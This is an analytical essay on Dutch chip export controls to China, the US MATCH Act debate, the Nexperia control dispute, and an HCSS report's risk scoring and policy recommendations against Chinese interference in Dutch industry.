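AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) argues for tighter controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also published a summary of it. The article cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese manufacturers were upgrading old ASML machines to produce 7 nm chips. ASML still sells and services equipment in China, and China works with Russia on battlefield AI, so the article argues that Dutch machines may indirectly strengthen Russia, the country that most threatens the Netherlands.

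The point about upgrades is strong, because a ban on new sales doesn't affect the machines Chinese factories already own, while a limit on servicing and spare parts would. The link to Russia is weaker, because cooperation on battlefield AI doesn't show that Russia receives chips made on Dutch machines.

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, objects above all to coercion. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", he said in Washington in June, as quoted in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He added that the matter concerned the core of the Dutch economy and was for the Dutch to decide. Sjoerdsma has also been tough on China. As a member of parliament, he sponsored the 2021 motion that called China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide. Teer pointed out in 2023 that this was one of the red lines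 the Dutch had crossed without large-scale retaliation.

He has a practical point as well as a principled one, because Washington can't enforce the controls without help from inspectors in the Netherlands and engineers at ASML, who know where the machines are and what they can do. But voluntary cooperation has been slow. The Dutch controls didn't cover the older immersion models until September 2024, which gave China plenty of time to stock up.

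ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The company has money at stake, but its argument has some merit, because a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to buy a worse domestic machine, and domestic toolmakers need customers to improve. But the Chinese government was already investing heavily in its chip industry before any of the immersion controls, as Teer and Bertolini noted in 2022. A ban would probably speed up work that China would do anyway. Whether that is worth it depends on how many years the Chinese toolmakers need, which nobody outside China seems to know with any confidence.

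Gore-Langton warns that halting maintenance could stall a large part of world chip production, much as the Nexperia dispute hit carmakers. This is a serious objection to a servicing ban covering all of China, whose factories make huge numbers of ordinary chips. It is a weaker objection to the House amendment, which requires licences for servicing only at factories that US agencies have listed for their part in advanced chip production.

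The cost to ASML is easier to estimate. The company earned €27 billion in China over three years, or between 26% and 36% of its revenue, according to figures from the broadcaster NOS reported in NL Times. The share has since fallen to about 20%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, while JPMorgan, cited by 葉, expects the bill to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%. That loss would hurt ASML, but its monopoly on EUV lithography would allow it to survive.

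American policy also looks inconsistent from The Hague. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) notes that Washington still allows Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China case by case. These are better than the AI chips China can make on ASML's older machines, and Teer's "almost all-in" does not describe a government that allows such sales. Supporters of the bill reply that a chip wears out, whereas a machine makes more chips. That is reasonable, but it would persuade the Dutch more if Nvidia were giving up a similar share of its sales.

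Teer and Bertolini wrote more than three years before the bill, so HCSS's view of it can only be inferred from their report. Their advice to get something in return for joining the American side suggests that they would have told the government to bargain over the MATCH Act rather than simply refuse. Their wish for leverage over the United States also conflicts with a law that lets Washington decide what ASML may sell. Girardi and Horan's more recent judgement that export controls are insufficient doesn't show whether HCSS would support the bill, since it could be a reason for stricter controls or for other kinds of protection.

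### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The government did try something like a bargain. On 23 June 2026, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led pact to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were already members. The Netherlands had attended the launch in December 2025 but waited to sign until the European Commission did too. According to Gore-Langton, the cabinet hoped being a reliable partner would convince Congress that the existing ASML controls were enough.

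Trust was low that same week. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had just accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence for the claim. Congress has not dropped the bill so far, though the Dutch may have hoped that joining Pax Silica would persuade it to.

By late November, Dutch members of parliament were backing the government. They warned that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" beside President Macron in Paris, and then announced his own appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner,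 Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should negotiate export controls. The White House told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's own initiative.

Supporters in Congress want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the defence bill. Faisal says the main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop Nvidia from selling its more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), dated 7 December, quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that the package also contains export-control legislation from Senator Pete Ricketts. Ricketts is the MATCH Act's lead sponsor in the Senate, so Banks may well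 have meant that bill, but he did not name it. If the MATCH Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

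## How does HCSS advise the Netherlands to protect its chip industry?

Export controls can stop ASML from shipping a machine to China, but a Dutch chip company can also lose its technology to a hacker, a departing engineer or a new owner. Girardi and Horan examine these other routes in *Beyond Borders* (HCSS, July 2026). They conclude that Chinese interference in Dutch industry is a systemic, long-term threat, and that Dutch policy is better suited to checking single deals than to detecting a slow loss of know-how.

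They study three industries (chips, shipping and aerospace) and take each through the same four steps. For chips, the steps go roughly like this:

1. Why would China interfere? It can't make the most advanced chips without foreign technology, above all ASML's EUV machines.
2. Where could it get in? Much of the know-how sits in one region, around Eindhoven. ASML guards its clean rooms fairly well, but suppliers, subcontractors and university partners are much more exposed. China is also a big customer and can threaten to buy less.
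3. What would it probably do? It could hack into companies, recruit insiders, withhold raw materials, or combine these.
4. How serious is the risk? The authors score its probability and its impact.

### How does the scoring work?

Each industry gets a score from 1 to 5 on eight indicators, four for probability and four for impact. The scores are based on interviews and a database of public cases.

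| Indicator | A score of 1 means | A score of 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Probability: strategic relevance | Hardly matters to China's goals | Critical to China's core interests |
| Probability: historical targeting | No known interference | Persistent, well-documented interference |
| Probability: accessibility | Very hard to reach or influence | Very easy to reach or influence |
| Probability: vulnerability | Strong governance, few weaknesses | Major weaknesses that outsiders can exploit |
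| Impact: economic | Negligible cost | Severe damage to the Dutch or European economy |
| Impact: technological | No effect on innovation | Long-term loss of a critical technology |
| Impact: supply chain | Minimal disruption | Breakdown of critical supply chains |
| Impact: security | No implications | Critical threat to Dutch or European security |

The combined risk scores are very high for chips, high for shipping and moderate to high for aerospace. Shipping scores high largely because of Rotterdam, which handles over 30% of the EU's container traffic and has a terminal partly owned by Chinese companies. In aerospace, the economic damage would be smaller, but much of the technology has military uses.

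The order of the three industries is plausible, but the ratings are less informative. Girardi and Horan picked these industries because they are important and vulnerable, so it is unsurprising that none was rated low. Adding or averaging the scores also lets a strong motive offset poor access, even though a spy without access can do no harm. And the score for historical targeting depends on known cases, so an industry looks safer if it fails to detect spying.

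HCSS rates the likelihood of single scenarios on the British Ministry of Defence's scale, on which "highly likely" means about 80 to 90% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. It considers it almost certain that China will keep interfering in the chip industry. That may well be right, but the forecast has no deadline, so nobody could ever show it to be wrong. In its 2022 survey, HCSS did ask experts about fixed periods of five and ten years.

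### What happened at NXP and ASML?

Most of the evidence of theft from Dutch chip companies comes from three cases. Between 2017 and 2020, a Chinese hacking group called Chimera stole chip designs from NXP's network.

Former ASML employees founded XTAL in the United States in 2014. ASML accused them of taking source code, sued, and won $845 million in damages. XTAL's founder now lives and works in Beijing.

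The third case came out in 2023, when ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had stolen data about its lithography machines from an internal system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*. Girardi and Horan write that a former employee accused of taking company secrets, apparently the same person, went to work for Huawei.

These cases show that people steal Dutch chip technology and that some of it probably ends up in China. They are weaker evidence that the Chinese government is behind the thefts. Girardi and Horan say the XTAL case shows how Beijing coerces current and former employees into stealing, but by their own account ASML sued over theft "for personal gain", and nothing they report about the case shows any coercion. They also present the Huawei case as an example of China's state recruitment programmes without showing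 that one recruited the employee. They would reply that Chinese spies often pose as private citizens, which makes the distinction hard to draw. That's fair, but it's a reason to leave the question open rather than attribute every theft to the state.

Their definition of foreign interference causes a similar problem. It covers only covert activity, yet their list of Chinese methods includes tariffs, export controls, joint-venture rules and even military exercises around Taiwan, none of which China hides. The distinction matters because a company needs counterintelligence to stop a spy but a second supplier to withstand an export ban. They are right that the methods can reinforce each other, and a government planning for a crisis should consider them together without treating them all as covert.

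HCSS puts China's share of ASML's sales at 15 to 20%, citing the data company Statista. That is close to the current share, but well below the 26 to 36% that the broadcaster NOS reported for the three years before. Using the lower figure weakens HCSS's argument, since a larger share would have given China more leverage.

### Why aren't export controls and investment screening enough?

Girardi and Horan consider export controls and investment screening necessary but insufficient. Export controls cover products, while screening covers owners through the Wet Vifo, a Dutch law that has let the government block takeovers in sensitive fields since 2023. Neither does much about an engineer who changes jobs, a supplier who gradually learns more, or an investor whose plans change after the government has approved the purchase.

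This is convincing up to a point, but hacking NXP and stealing ASML's code were already illegal, and ASML won its case against XTAL under existing law. The failure was mostly in the companies' own security. The three thefts are a good argument for improving that security but a rather poor one for more investor screening, for which the main evidence is Nexperia.

### What could the government do about Nexperia?

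Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, before the Wet Vifo existed. When the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, decided in September 2025 that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was mismanaging the company and moving crucial technology to China, he invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952. Girardi told EE Times in November 2025 that the Wet Vifo is for screening investments, while the older law gives the state operational control in a crisis.

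That control lasted less than two months, until Karremans suspended his order in November 2025. The lasting change came from the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director in October 2025 and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

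The Act let a minister step in quickly but gave him no power over a factory in China. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China blocked exports from the plant, and the Dutch side stopped sending it wafers. The Chinese unit then found other suppliers. The unit's top executive says it was mass-producing on 12-inch wafers within 11 months, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*.

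Nexperia's own lawyers partly support what the executive said, although an executive at a product launch is not the most reliable source. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects all the allegations and says the court-appointed managers discriminate against Chinese investors, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (Global Times, 2026). Wingtech has its own case in Dongguan, where it is seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. The court there has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company.

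On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports fines of €5 million per violation or per day for most obligations, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials may now look for investors to take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide the company, but say Wingtech already controls the Chinese part, so in practice much of the split has happened.

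Girardi had expected a milder fight, telling EE Times that China was "likely to delay rather than disrupt" and that she did not expect complete interruptions. China did agree to ease its export block that same month as part of a deal with Trump, but carmakers had already run short, and a year later the company is split in two. Karremans made a similar mistake, according to Clingendael's chapter in *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by ETNC, a network of European think tanks. He thought a far-reaching Chinese response was unlikely and did not tell Beijing in advance. The chapter contrasts this with ASML, where regular talks and visits helped the Dutch avoid strong retaliation. It adds that China also had a reason to hold back, because it still hoped to keep buying ASML's machines.

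### What do Girardi and Horan recommend?

They have five recommendations for the country as a whole:

1. Set up a Foreign Interference Council under the national counterterrorism coordinator, and a secure channel through which companies and the intelligence services can warn each other.
2. Make security standards mandatory in sensitive industries, including staff screening that depends on what a person can access.
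3. Create a fund with the EU and NATO to replace risky foreign equipment, such as server motherboards and port cranes, with extra money in a crisis.
4. Publish regular unclassified assessments of foreign interference, and coordinate more closely with the EU and NATO.
5. Manage the country's dependence on China, and China's dependence on the Netherlands, instead of trying to end both.

HCSS advises widening the Wet Vifo to cover the risk that know-how leaves after a purchase, and requiring audits of high-risk investments. It also recommends public and private funding for chip production, packaging and materials; security certificates for companies that handle the most advanced technology; and stricter vetting at sensitive sites. It says the Netherlands should keep cooperating with China in a few narrow areas where each side needs the other.

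The audits look like the best of these. The government already plans to extend the Wet Vifo to more sectors and technologies, according to the ETNC chapter, but that wouldn't help with a company that changes course after approval, and an audit might. Girardi suggested to EE Times that companies have independent local boards, with directors who have no ties to the foreign parent. That could help for the same reason, and it would be far less drastic than taking control in an emergency.

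The council is also sensible, since companies usually notice an attack before the government does. But it would not have solved the Nexperia problem as Clingendael describes it, which was that one ministry acted without making enough use of what other parts of the government knew about China.

### Would companies go along?

*How Dutch companies deal with economic security* (Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp, 2025) is a Clingendael survey requested by the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Ninety companies took part between May and July 2025, and 67 finished the questionnaire. Only about 11 of the 90 were in semiconductors. Business associations helped with the survey, so it may overrepresent companies that already follow economic security.

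Even so, at most a third of them knew of any given government support tool. Some 87% saw risks to their company, but many had not acted on them. For supply chains, 61% saw a risk and 38% had taken measures. For investments and takeovers, 32% saw a risk and 19% had taken measures. For staff policy, more companies had taken measures (31%) than saw a risk (22%).

This suggests that supply chains deserve at least as much attention as vetting, though "measures" can range from a serious background check to filling in a form. The most common obstacle was cost, which 67% of companies named. That supports creating a fund, but Girardi and Horan do not say how much money theirs would need. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues are more hesitant about compulsory rules. They found that new laws are the most common reason companies look for information, but they worry about the regulatory burden and would consult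 businesses first.

### Can companies screen staff without discriminating?

Dutch employers can ask for a certificate of conduct, but it does not cover an applicant's conduct outside the EU. Girardi and Horan want companies to identify their most valuable secrets and most closely check the people with access to them. The checks would look for debts, personal ties and other circumstances that could expose someone to bribery or blackmail. A student worker would get a lighter check than a senior IT administrator.

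HCSS acknowledges that screening people solely because of their ethnicity would be illegal, but it also wants companies not to hire people affiliated with institutions that Beijing is known to use for espionage. Although such a rule doesn't mention nationality, it would mostly affect Chinese applicants, and a neutral rule can still be unlawful if it disadvantages one group much more than others without a good enough reason. Checks based on access to secrets are easier to defend because they apply to everyone in the same job. A blanket ban on graduates of certain universities would be much harder to justify, especially for jobs with no such access.

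The Dutch Research Council and others have warned that the government's plan to screen foreign researchers who work with sensitive knowledge could lead to discrimination and make Dutch institutions less attractive. Girardi and Horan want to build on that plan, although they recognise how heavily the chip industry relies on foreign talent.

Screening new hires also probably wouldn't have prevented the known cases. The employee whose theft ASML disclosed in 2023 worked in China, and someone who passes every check can still decide to steal years later. Limiting what each employee can download and monitoring for excessive downloads would probably do more to prevent theft and raise fewer legal problems.

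### What is managed interdependence?

Girardi and Horan's last and most original recommendation is that the Netherlands keep trading with China, but set conditions such as protection of intellectual property and hold on to the stages that matter most, including design, software and servicing. It would also publish a list of areas where cooperation is safe, such as climate technology and public health. They include international standards-setting on this list, which is strange because elsewhere they describe China's plan to dominate global standards as a motive for interference.

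HCSS proposes "export measurement" to find out whether China still needs Dutch technology. The government would record which critical products go to Chinese buyers without blocking the sales. These records should provide an early warning if China starts to need a product less.

Suppose a Dutch company makes a pump for chip machines. In 2027, Chinese factories need 500 such pumps and buy 400 from the Dutch company, so they depend on it for 80% of their supply. By 2029 they need 1,000 and still buy 400 from it. The Dutch share has halved to 40%, but the export records show 400 pumps in both years. The government would see the change only if it estimated how many pumps China needs in total.

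Stockpiling could cause the opposite error. If Chinese factories needed 500 pumps but bought 800, they would appear to be growing more dependent on the supplier when they were preparing to do without it. Falling sales are ambiguous too, since they could result from Dutch export controls, full warehouses or a good Chinese competitor. HCSS itself notes another gap, which is that a Chinese company can obtain technology without any export by building a factory in Europe.

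Still, the proposal is worth trying. It would cost much less than a ban, and the government could begin with a few products for which it can estimate Chinese demand. Deciding how to respond to a warning would be harder, because the leverage would already be shrinking and using it would give China even more reason to find another supplier. Nexperia's Chinese unit says it needed less than a year to replace its European wafers. China has been trying for much longer to replace ASML's EUV machines, so Dutch leverage there is likely to last much longer.
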